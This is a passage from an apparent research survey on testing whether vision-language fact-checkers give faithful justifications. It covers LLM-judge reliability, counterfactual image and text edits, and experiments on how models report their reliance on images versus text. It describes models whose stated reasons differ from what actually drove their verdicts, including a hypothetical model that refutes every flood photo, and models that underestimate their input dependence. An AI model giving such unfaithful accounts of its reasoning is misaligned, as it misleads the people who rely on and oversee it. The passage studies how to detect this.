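The human ratings don't resolve it either. Three annotators, two for German and one for French, rated 50 claims per language, all with text-only justifications. Like GPT-4o, they rated Gemini the best of three models. But the two German annotators' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.419 for correctness, 0.108 for completeness and −0.043 for coherence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues reasonably point out that alpha falls when nearly all ratings are similar, and that the annotators' coherence ratings differed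 by only 0.46 on average on a 10-point scale. However, the researchers calculated agreement after averaging each annotator's ratings of the three models' outputs, so the figures don't show how often the annotators agreed about a particular justification.

### Irrelevant images can change a judge's answer

A judge that can see the images may not score justifications for image-text claims any better. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen VLM judges and found that images can change their judgments even when the images should make no difference.

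The judges labelled how a phrase was used in each of 200 sentences, choosing from four labels that ranged from fully figurative to fully literal. In "After a long illness, he kicked the bucket," for example, "kicked the bucket" is figurative. They labelled each sentence without an image, with an image of the meaning the sentence used, and with an image of the opposite meaning, such as somebody kicking an actual bucket. In the main experiment, the prompt included an instruction to ignore the image.

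Adding an image that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. GPT-4o, the judge that Hüsünbeyi and colleagues used, changed its labels less often than most judges did. The matching image changed 14.5% of its labels, the misleading image changed 12.2%, and deleting the instruction changed 8.8%.

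The misleading images did not pull the labels towards the meaning they showed, although one would expect them to. When a judge gave different labels for the two images, only 37% of the changes went in that direction. Agreement with the human majority also stayed almost the same, because the images made the judges right about some sentences and wrong about others, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Agreement was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one.

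This suggests that a VLM judge's average score for fact-check justifications could be stable even if its scores for individual justifications are not. The instability would matter little when ranking systems over hundreds of claims, but it would matter a lot when deciding whether to publish a particular justification. The evidence is indirect, though. Distinguishing degrees of figurative meaning is a subtle task, and the human annotators agreed only moderately. In fact-checking, the judge is also supposed to use the image. The images here were "irrelevant" only in that the instructions ruled them out, since Omar and colleagues did not test pictures unrelated to the sentence.

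### Checking the text against the evidence

A judge can also check directly whether the retrieved evidence supports a justification. For example, a justification should fail if it states that the photo was online in 2026 but the only retrieved page with the photo dates from 2019. A correct paraphrase should pass even if a human annotator would have worded it differently.

An early test of this approach gave discouraging results. In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo explain verdicts on text-only political claims. They define faithfulness as factual consistency with the evidence, which is called evidence support in this report.

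To try to improve the explanations, Kim and colleagues set up a debate between several copies of the model. Two looked for errors, one with a list of error types and one without, and revised their feedback after reading each other's. A third decided whether they agreed, and a fourth used their feedback to rewrite the explanation. Kim and colleagues compared the debate with a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and a single model that criticised its own work.

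G-Eval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, gave all four methods average scores between 4.70 and 4.99 out of 5. Human annotators examined 20 samples and found far more problems:

| Method | Explanations without errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 25 |
| Reasoning first | 5% | 42 |
| Self-criticism | 20% | 32 |
| Debate | 30% | 17 |

Part of this gap comes from how the two scales work. The human annotators looked for nine types of error, including irrelevant evidence, so an explanation could fail because of a harmless remark about a comedian's best-known jokes. An explanation with one such flaw might deserve 4.8 out of 5. But the scales don't explain the whole gap, because the judge's ranking of the explanations also barely agreed with the human ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.008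 and 0.150. It was highest when the judge rated one sentence at a time and had the list of error types.

The debate also produced some doubtful corrections. For a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy had written a list of jokes about a nation "run by idiots", the model's explanation began with the correct statement that the claim suggests he wrote it. Both debaters eventually called this an error because he had not written the list, mistaking a description of the claim for an endorsement of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo are long out of date, and 20 samples are very few, so these results shouldn't be used to judge current models, but they show why a person needs to check a near-perfect score from a judge.

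Wen and colleagues use a stricter version of the same idea with current models. Their system starts with four explanations of each claim in different styles, and GPT-5.6 Luna audits each one. It checks whether the explanation keeps the meaning of the verdict, whether the evidence supports its factual statements, and whether it overstates what the evidence establishes. If an explanation fails, another model revises it up to twice using the auditor's feedback. Wen and colleagues keep a claim only if all four explanations pass both this audit and a separate style check.

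The instructions for writing the explanations suit image-text claims well. Under them, a picture's appearance alone does not establish its date, place or authenticity, and a fact-checker's logo on an image is not independent proof. An explanation that placed the flood photo in city B because the streets looked familiar would break the rule about appearance.

In the final tests, three LLM judges applied the same criteria and decided by majority vote. The share of rewritten explanations that passed ranged from 74.02% for a small Qwen model to 99.08% for GPT-6 Astra. These pass rates are easier to interpret than a score of 4.8 out of 5, because failing means the majority found a specific kind of fault. But they still depend on the judges. Wen and colleagues' own system passed 95.76% of the time with the three judges and 93.32% with GPT-5.6 Luna alone. The judges also check only whether the rewritten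 text keeps the original verdict, so an explanation with a wrong verdict could still pass if the evidence was equally misleading.

### Why the same text always gets the same score

More accurate judges would fix many of these problems, but their scores still wouldn't measure faithfulness. To see why, write any of these scores as a function

$$S(j, c, r, E)$$

where $j$ is the justification, $c$ is the claim with its verdict, $r$ is the reference justification, if there is one, and $E$ is the evidence. Nothing in the function describes how the model behaves. If two models write the same justification for the same claim and verdict from the same evidence, they get the same score, however differently they reached the verdict.

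A model that refutes every flood photo could write the same two sentences as a model that relied on the date and the shop sign. ROUGE-1, embedding similarity, Ev2R, G-Eval and an audit against the evidence would all give the two texts the same score. A researcher would have to examine the models themselves to tell them apart.

These scores can penalise faithfulness. The model that refutes every flood photo could instead have written, "I refuted this post because it shows a flood, and most of the flood photos I was trained on were recycled." That would explain its verdict accurately and give its developers a useful warning. But it would share few words with the reference, cover none of its facts, and have no support in the retrieved pages, so a developer who chose between the two texts by score would pick the unfaithful one.

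## Can editing the image or the text show whether the stated reasons mattered?

Two models that write the same justification for the flood post may react differently when a researcher edits the post or the evidence. If the edit puts the name of a city A shop on the sign, or this week's date on the old news page, a model that relied on those details should change its output, while a model that refutes every flood photo would still refute this one. Researchers call a controlled change to one part of the input a counterfactual edit. They first used such edits to test explanations on text, where an edit can be as small as one word.

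### Two tests on text

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of T5, a small language model, to give answers and explanations on three text-only tasks. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In CoS-E, it answers multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In ComVE, it picks which of two sentences goes against common sense.

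Their counterfactual test checks whether an explanation leaves out reasons that affected the answer. An editing model tries inserting words at several places in the input until the answer changes. Only the inserted words are different, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention at least one of them. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the editing model changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But the new explanation said that a man is not a tall person and didn't mention the colour.

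Atanasova and colleagues also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. Using both methods, they found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of test inputs in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE and 59% in CoS-E. The CoS-E figure comes from a model whose answer changed on 67% of inputs, and whose explanation left out the inserted words in 88% of those cases. These figures depend on how hard the researchers search, so they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. The editor tried four positions with four candidates each, and a longer search would probably have found more failures.

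The input reconstruction test checks whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the answer. One ComVE model had to reject one of two sentences, "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly rejected the sentence about monkeys and gave the explanation that monkeys have short necks. The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation. If the stated reason had been enough, the model should have rejected the sentence about monkeys having long necks again. Instead, it rejected the explanation and gave a new one, that monkeys have long necks.

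Between 23% and 40% of ComVE explanations failed this test, depending on how the researchers trained the model. On e-SNLI, the results table shows failures for 8% to 10% of the test set, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 14%. The researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs, because the explanation had to follow a template such as "X is the same as Y". Of the inputs they could rebuild, about 17% to 24% failed. They found no way to rebuild the CoS-E questions.

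Reconstruction would probably reveal little about why a VLM refuted the flood post. If a researcher gave the VLM the caption and its own two-sentence justification, without the photo or the web pages, it would probably answer "refuted" even if something else had determined its original verdict. Almost any capable model would, because the justification plainly implies that answer.

Some of the T5 models explained an answer they were given, while others wrote the explanation without seeing the answer. Neither group's explanations were consistently more faithful. This is modest evidence, from small and old models, that writing the reasons before the verdict doesn't by itself make them faithful.

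### Measuring how far the answer moved

A model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by copying its whole input into every explanation, since the copy will always contain the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this flaw. It also points out that the test counts an insertion that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, because the top answer may change, but ignores one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

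They therefore measure how far an insertion moves all the probabilities. If $P(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ before the insertion and $Q(x)$ the probability after it, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when all the probability moves to answers that had none before. In one example, a model was given a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage and had to judge the statement that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" cut the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a distance of about 0.70. Its explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation includes the word that changed the answer.

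Siegel and colleagues repeat this for many insertions and calculate the correlation between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is positive if the model mentions words more often when they matter, so a model that mentions every word gets no credit. The table shows their results for Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, when it answered before explaining. ECQA is a set of commonsense questions with longer human explanations than those in CoS-E.

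| Dataset | Answer changes that the explanation left out (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The model's explanations for ECQA look best on the original test and worst on the new one because they repeat large parts of the question. A fact-checker that listed every page it retrieved would have the same advantage on the original test.

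The correlation needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always make available. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, replaced the distance with whether the top answer changed. Across their experiments, this version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation. If a model mentioned 90% of the insertions that changed its answer and 90% of those that didn't, it would score 90% on the original test but have a correlation of zero, because its mentions wouldn't show which insertions changed the answer.

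Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models this way and found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful. But even a model that was strong for its time could give an unfaithful explanation that no reader would suspect. The researchers gave Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, a description of a man sweeping the ground while somebody else entered a building, and asked whether the man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation sounded sensible but cited only the sweeping, and didn't mention the word "greyish", which had changed the answer.

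Inserting random adjectives can also produce very odd sentences. *Self-Critique and Refinement* uses a GPT model to write the insertions so that the edited text stays coherent.

Another weakness is that the software used in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) searches for the exact word that was inserted, so an explanation that used a synonym would count as unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases, but current models vary their wording much more than T5 did.

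### Editing what the model claims to have seen

Images are harder to edit in this way. As Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out, an image has no obvious equivalent of a single inserted word, which is why their CCMR score changes a classifier's hidden state instead. Image editors that follow written instructions now offer a more direct route. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, used them to change the details that a VLM had cited. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, turned the method, EDCT for short, into a benchmark. It works as follows:

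1. The VLM answers a question about an image and then gives its reasons in the same conversation.
2. A language model extracts up to two visual concepts from the reasons, such as the oval shape of a ball, and writes an editing instruction for each.
3. An image editor changes the concept and tries to leave everything else alone.
4. Software outlines the object and compares the two images. More than 10% of the pixels inside the outline must have changed, and fewer than 30% of those outside it. If an edit fails, the system tries once more and then discards it.
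5. The VLM answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer.
6. An LLM judge gives the new answer and the new explanation a score of 0 or 1 each.

The answer's score, $AC_i$, is 1 if the new answer fits the image after edit $i$. The explanation's score, $EF_i$, is 1 if the new explanation relies only on things that are still true of the image. With $k$ edits, the overall score is

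$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} AC_i \cdot EF_i$$

Multiplying the two means that an edit earns credit only if the model passes both checks.

One VLM identified a sport as rugby, citing the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round soccer ball, the VLM still answered "rugby" and still cited an oval ball, so it scored 0. In another test, a VLM dated a street scene to the 1950s, citing the cars. When the editor put in cars from the 1990s, the VLM changed both the decade and its reasons, so it scored 1.

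The 2025 version required the output to change whenever someone altered a decisive concept. The 2026 version drops this requirement because an answer may rest on several details. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still call it a car after the headlights are removed, as long as its explanation stops citing them.

Ding and colleagues ran the 2026 benchmark on 300 image-question pairs: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about the positions and orientations of objects. The table shows the average scores.

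| Model | Everyday scenes | Driving | Spatial questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Even the best model failed about 40% of the time. The models generally did better on answers than on explanations, so they sometimes corrected an answer while still citing something that was no longer in the image. Small differences between models mean little because scores vary from run to run. Five runs of the full benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.578, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The researchers chose the images partly because edits were likely to matter, so the scores don't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use.

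### What else can lower the score

Scores depend noticeably on which language model extracts the concepts and judges the answers. With the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 when Qwen3-235B did both jobs and 0.54 when GPT-5.2 did them. Ding and colleagues reported a larger gap in the 2025 version, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing both jobs and 0.555 with Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have judged answers from a model in its own family more leniently, but it may also have chosen concepts that led to easier edits.

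Human ratings give some support to the scores from Qwen3-235B. Two people judged 100 edits that both considered valid, and they agreed on 88. The automatic score matched their shared judgment in 83 of those 88. This comparison covered one combination of VLM, judge and editor, so it does not show whether GPT-5.2's lower scores are less accurate.

The judge also has no access to the images, only to the editing instruction, the answers and the explanations, so it has to infer what the edit produced. If the editor left part of the old object visible, the judge could penalise a VLM for describing the image correctly. The 30% limit on changes outside the outline is also generous. On the flood photo, an edit to the sign could change a quarter of the street and still pass.

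A VLM can also fail because it misreads the edited image. In a small side study, Ding and colleagues edited 48 driving images and asked Qwen3-VL 8B how many wheel axles a vehicle had. Its accuracy fell from 69.0% on the originals to 34.5% on the edited images. The model only had to give a number, so unfaithful explanations can't have caused the drop. Some of the failures on the main benchmark are probably misreadings too. For example, a model could rely on the ball as it claimed but mistake the new ball for an oval one.

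### Editing the flood post

EDCT edits only images, but the same idea works for retrieved pages. Suppose a system refutes the flood post and gives its usual two reasons, the 2019 date and the shop sign. A researcher makes two edits, each starting from the original material:

- **The sign.** The researcher replaces the name on the sign with that of a shop in city A and supplies a matching business listing. The 2019 date still refutes the caption. The system answers "refuted" and now cites only the date, so it passes both checks and scores 1 × 1 = 1.
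- **The date.** The researcher changes the date on the news page from 2019 to this week. The sign still shows that the photo comes from city B, so "refuted" is still correct. But the system again writes that the photo was online in 2019. It passes only the answer check and scores 1 × 0 = 0.

The overall score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The second result suggests that the sentence about 2019 did not come from the page the system received. It might have come from training data that included the real photo, for example.

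The model that refutes every flood photo and then writes its reasons from whatever evidence it has gets a perfect score of 1. It outputs "refuted" after both edits, citing the date after the first and the sign after the second. Neither detail affects its verdict, but the test doesn't reveal this because either detail is enough to refute the post, so "refuted" is still correct when only one is changed.

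To expose this model, the researcher has to change the sign and the date together. Nothing in the evidence then contradicts the caption, so a model that relied on those details should stop refuting the post. The 2026 version of EDCT would do this, because it applies the second edit on top of the first. But it edits only two concepts, and a justification with three sufficient reasons would need a third edit.

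Even the combined edit would not show that the water had determined the verdict, because the justification never mentions the water and EDCT edits only what the model cites. The insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues is better suited to finding omitted causes because it doesn't start from the explanation. The equivalent here would be to remove the water and leave the sign, the date and the caption alone. The post would still be false, so a change of verdict to "supported" would be good evidence that the model had relied on the water.

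### Problems specific to fact-checking

Editing the photo can change the evidence by accident. A reverse image search might not match the edited photo with the 2019 news page, and the system would then lose the date as well as the sign, so the researcher has to save the search results and give the system the same pages each time.

If the system can process the picture on a saved news page, it may detect that the sign there differs from the one in the post. It could then reasonably refute the post on the grounds that someone had altered the photo. To avoid this, the researcher has to edit both copies of the picture. Systems that receive only the text of retrieved pages, such as the one by Ullrich and Drchal, would not detect the difference.

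The edited photo is also a manipulated image, which a fact-checker is supposed to catch. When a VLM has to name a sport, it doesn't matter that software painted the ball. But a fact-checker that spots traces of editing around the shop sign would be right to report them, even though a judge expecting a sentence about city A might mark that answer as a failure. A useful control would be to have the editor repaint the sign with its original name. If that also changed the verdict or the reasons, the traces of editing would be the likely cause.

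Text is easier to control than images because a researcher can change "2019" precisely and without leaving marks, provided the year doesn't also appear in the headline, the web address or a reader's comment. The facts that show an image is out of context are usually outside the picture, so editing the caption and the retrieved pages may be more informative than editing the photo.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

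Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that editing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs before and after an edit, but faithfulness concerns the process that produced the answer. A model could use one set of internal pathways to answer and another to explain, and still give outputs that are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

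They also ran several such tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. Tests that all measured one property would probably agree more. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, likewise found that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about which explanations are most faithful.

Siegel and colleagues reply that an edit does provide some evidence about the model's reasoning. If changing a detail changes the output, the output depends on that detail in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that examining a model's internals can also mislead, since one method for reading a model's knowledge from its activations picked up features that were often unrelated to knowledge.

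The reply is convincing about what a model depends on. If changing the date on the news page flips the verdict, the model used the date, whatever its internal pathways look like, and a justification that omits the date leaves out something important. The objection is stronger when a model passes. Suppose a model refutes any post whose photo appears on an old page. It would pass, because its verdict would change with the date and its justification would mention the date. But it would also refute the accurate caption "City B, 2019", which shows that it doesn't compare the date with the caption. A further edit can reveal this rule, but no finite set of edits can rule out every other rule.

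Ding and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own scores. They treat a failure as evidence of a faithfulness gap, but a pass as showing only that the edits revealed no inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank propose an alternative, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. It gets closer to how the model processes its input, but they don't claim it measures faithfulness either.

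### The nearest tests to image-text fact-checking

A brief search found no study that applies these tests to fact-checks of image-text claims, although it could have missed one. The closest work covers text-only fact-checking and the simpler task of matching images with sentences.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used simple factual questions to check how well faithfulness tests work. For example, they gave one copy of a language model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only for the first copy, so a good test should give it a higher score for that copy. Choosing at random would get this right half the time.

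The insertion test scored 0.000 on this task and on three others, with both models that Zaman and Srivastava used. These scores are less bad than they sound, because the test was pass-or-fail and counted ties as failures. Zaman and Srivastava inserted random adjectives and wrote the explanations in advance, so neither explanation was likely to contain the inserted adjective, and the two would nearly always have tied. Several other tests improved greatly when they replaced pass-or-fail scores with graded ones. One rose from 0.030 to 0.752 on the factual questions. A graded insertion test like that of Siegel and colleagues might improve too, but Zaman and Srivastava did not try one.

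Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the insertion test to three open VLMs. One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence matched an image, which resembles checking a caption without outside evidence. They found edit-based tests informative when the model had to choose from fixed answers. On open-ended questions, the tests tended to give scores of 0% or 100%, partly because it is hard to tell whether a reworded answer means the same thing. For example, one insertion changed a model's answer about a horse's location from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection", and both could be true. Fact-checkers mostly avoid this problem because they choose from a few fixed verdicts.

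But fixed verdicts do not help if the model always gives the same one. BakLLaVA, one of the VLMs, labelled every image-sentence pair in a large set a mismatch, including all the correct ones. An insertion is unlikely to change such a model's answer, so the model is unlikely to fail the test, however poor its explanations are. The same would be true of a fact-checker that refutes nearly every claim. Researchers who use the insertion test on fact-checkers should therefore report how many verdicts their edits changed, as well as how many of those changes the justifications explained.

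## Do models report correctly how far they relied on the image and the text?

A justification for the flood post can describe the shop sign accurately even if the model would have refuted the caption without the photo. Suppose the model has learned that captions ending in "this week" are usually false. It refutes the post because of those words, then writes about the sign because it was prompted to give reasons. A reader will assume that the model compared the photo with the caption. If the next post pairs the same caption with a genuine photo of this week's flood, the model will refute that too.

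Accuracy scores may not show whether a model relied on the image. When nearly all the claims in a dataset are false, as in AVerImaTeC, a model can score well by guessing from the caption alone.

### How often the text settles the verdict

In several tests, misinformation detectors barely needed the image. In *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on three datasets of news and social media posts. They replaced each image with a white rectangle or with the image from another post, and then did the equivalent to the text. In most cases, accuracy fell only slightly without the right image but much further without the right text. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the text usually covers the whole story while the image shows one scene. That is plausible, but the results would be much the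 same if the false posts simply had a recognisable writing style.

*NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) describes a model that received both images and captions but barely used the images. The dataset has 545 images from Nepali media, each paired once with an accurate caption and once with a false one. A model that read only the captions reached a macro-F1 of 94.65 out of 100, and the best model with both inputs reached 94.56. Swapping the test images or blacking them out changed at most one of that model's 228 verdicts. Punctuation explained much of the two models' performance, because 97.8% of the accurate captions ended with a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, compared with 10.8% of the false ones. After Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained both models, their scores fell to 73.90 and 72.58. These models don't write justifications, but one that did might describe the photo in detail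 even though its verdict depended on punctuation.

The pattern reverses on other datasets. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, evaluated 675 detectors across three datasets, varying the image encoder, the text encoder, the classifier and the way of combining the two inputs. They measured macro-precision, the share of a label's predictions that are correct, averaged over the labels. Removing the images lowered it by 13.42 points on average, and removing the text lowered it by 4.83. The difference was largest on MiRAGeNews, which includes AI-generated news images, where the losses were 21.68 and 6.48 points. A classifier may be able to spot traces of an image generator there without comparing the image with the text. On the more varied MMFakeBench, the losses were 9.62 and 6.61 points. Which input matters more therefore depends heavily on the dataset,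 so a developer has to test each system.

### Unnecessary images can still change a verdict

*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (April 2026) examined when a fact-checker needs visual evidence, using claims from MOCHEG, where images serve only as evidence. Four VLMs first judged the claims from the text evidence that journalists had used, then received an image as well. All four became less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.5% with an image from the fact-check and to 63.0% with an automatically retrieved one. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell the most, from 49.6% to 46.2% and 41.2% respectively.

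The images did help with some claims. If we count GPT-4o as correct on a claim when any set of evidence led it to the correct verdict, its accuracy is 68.0%. This somewhat overstates what it could achieve, because choosing the best set for each claim requires already knowing the answer, and lucky guesses count as successes.

The researchers examined 112 claims for which adding the image changed GPT-4o's verdict, from wrong to right in 51 cases and from right to wrong in 61. Two annotators judged the image necessary for only 32 of them. One necessary image was a screenshot from *The Simpsons*, for a claim that the show's mayor cancels a trip to the Bahamas while he is there. The text evidence was about a real mayor in Texas. The other 80 images repeated the text or were irrelevant, such as a plain portrait of someone the claim mentioned.

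Those 80 images are a problem for justifications because GPT-4o's verdict changed when it received them. A model can rely on an image that isn't needed to check the claim. A sensible writer would not mention a politician's portrait, for example, but if the portrait changed the verdict, leaving it out makes the justification less faithful. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since GPT-4o's results varied slightly from run to run.

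The same paper describes a system in which one VLM assesses in writing whether the image is necessary and a second VLM gives the verdict. With the journalists' evidence, the system was 61.2% accurate, compared with 56.3% without the assessment. Withholding the images that the first model labelled unnecessary gave 57.4%. The assessment evidently helped as advice, but it describes what the second model should use, and nobody checked whether that model followed it.

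### Taking an input away

A direct way to check a model's account of its inputs is to remove one and run the model again. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this in two ways. In the first, the model starts with both inputs:

1. The model answers a question and states what it would have answered from each input alone.
2. In separate runs with a plain prompt, the model answers from both inputs, from the first alone and from the second alone.
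3. The researchers compare the stated answers with the actual ones.

In the second, the model starts with one input:

1. The model answers, states what it would answer if it also had the missing input, and says whether the input it has is sufficient.
2. The researchers restore the missing input and run the model with the plain prompt.
3. They check whether the answer changed and whether the model had predicted a change.

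For the first version, they use a simple rule to work out which input an answer depended on. Call the inputs $A$ and $B$. If $w$ is the answer from both together and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the answers from each alone, then

$$\delta(a, w) = \{m \in \{A, B\} : a_m = w\}$$

The rule identifies which inputs, image or text, can reproduce on their own the answer the model gives with both. If only one can, that input was decisive. If each can, either was sufficient, and if neither can, the model needed both. Javadov and colleagues apply the rule separately to the model's report and to its behavior.

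Here is how the flood post might come out for the model that distrusts "this week":

| Input | Stated verdict | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and caption | Refuted | Refuted |
| Caption alone | Not enough evidence | Refuted |
| Photo alone | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
| Result of the rule | Both needed | Caption decisive |

The model describes itself as comparing the photo with the caption, but it would have given the same verdict without the photo.

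A real fact-checker also has retrieved pages, which complicates the test. The text of the 2019 news page is evidence about the photo, and a system that keeps this page can reasonably refute the post without the photo. So the researcher has to remove the reverse image search results along with the photo.

The rule also doesn't distinguish a sufficient input from an irrelevant one. A system that refutes everything will output "refuted" from the photo alone and from the caption alone, so under the rule either input counts as sufficient. Running the system with neither input would expose this. Javadov and colleagues ran a similar check on their film-genre task by giving the open models only the film's title. The models reached 60% to 93% of their score with the plot summary and poster, presumably because their training data covered many of the films.

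The second version of the test produces two rates. The predicted rate, $\rho_{\mathrm{pred}}$, is the share of cases in which the model states that the missing input would change its answer. The actual rate, $\rho_{\mathrm{exec}}$, is the share in which restoring the input does change it. The gap is

$$\Delta = \rho_{\mathrm{exec}} - \rho_{\mathrm{pred}}$$

A positive gap means that the model underestimates how much the missing input matters to its answers.

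### What ten models predicted and what they did

Javadov and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open VLMs with 2 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, none of which was fact-checking.

| Task | The two inputs | Median predicted change | Median actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Parity of a function (such as even or odd) | Formula and graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |
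| Maximum flow through a network | Table of numbers and drawing | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Questions about driving scenes | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

The test covered 80 settings, combining ten models, four tasks and two choices of which input was missing, the image or the text. In 78 settings, restoring the missing input changed answers more often than the models predicted, and in the other two no answers changed. The models rarely warned that the one input they had was insufficient, but their warnings were fairly reliable. In the film-genre task, when a model gave this warning, restoring the other input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But the models had given the warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed.

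When given both inputs, the models also overstated how often one was enough. On film genres, they needed both for 38.0% of items but reported this for 14.3%. They reported that the plot summary was decisive for 48.8% of items, but their answers showed that it was decisive for 25.5%. These figures are totals, so they don't show how often a model's report was correct for a particular film.

The 70.1% figure is partly due to the counting method, since each answer was a set of genres and adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. Asking for a self-report also affected the answers. On film genres, the open models gave different answers to the same single input under the two prompts in a median of 59.8% of cases. Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only plain-prompt answers, and actual change for the open models was still 60.6%, against a predicted 8.8%. For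 the same eight models, a looser rule for matching genres gave 62.9%. The gap is clearly real, but a fact-checker with three or four possible verdicts would probably change its answer much less often than a model listing genres.

The prompt's wording explains some of the remaining gap between predicted and actual change. The prompt told the models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, which may have encouraged them to predict no change. When the researchers removed this sentence for two of the models, the median predicted change on film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Actual change was 68.8%, so removing the sentence closed more than a third of the gap. Across four alternative wordings and all the tasks, actual change was higher than predicted in 52 of 64 settings, equal in eight and lower in four.

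Letting the models reason first made little difference in the one comparison available, which covered two small Gemma models. The actual change exceeded the predicted change in all 16 of their settings. Readers can't rely on the reasoning itself either. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* that it gives only a partial view of which input drove a VLM's answer.

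The results were more encouraging on the driving questions, for which annotators had marked the camera view that supported each answer. When a model's statements singled out one set of cameras, it was the right set in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% when the model's actual answers singled one out. The models could locate the evidence well, even though they misjudged what their own answers depended on. This result is tentative because it comes from only 55 questions.

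The full test takes six runs per item, three with each prompt. It needs only the model's answers, so a researcher can use it on commercial models without access to their weights or probabilities.

### Sharing out the credit

Removing the whole image or text shows whether the verdict changes, but not how much each input contributed when the verdict stays the same. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit for a result among the players who produced it. Here, the players are parts of the input and the result is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

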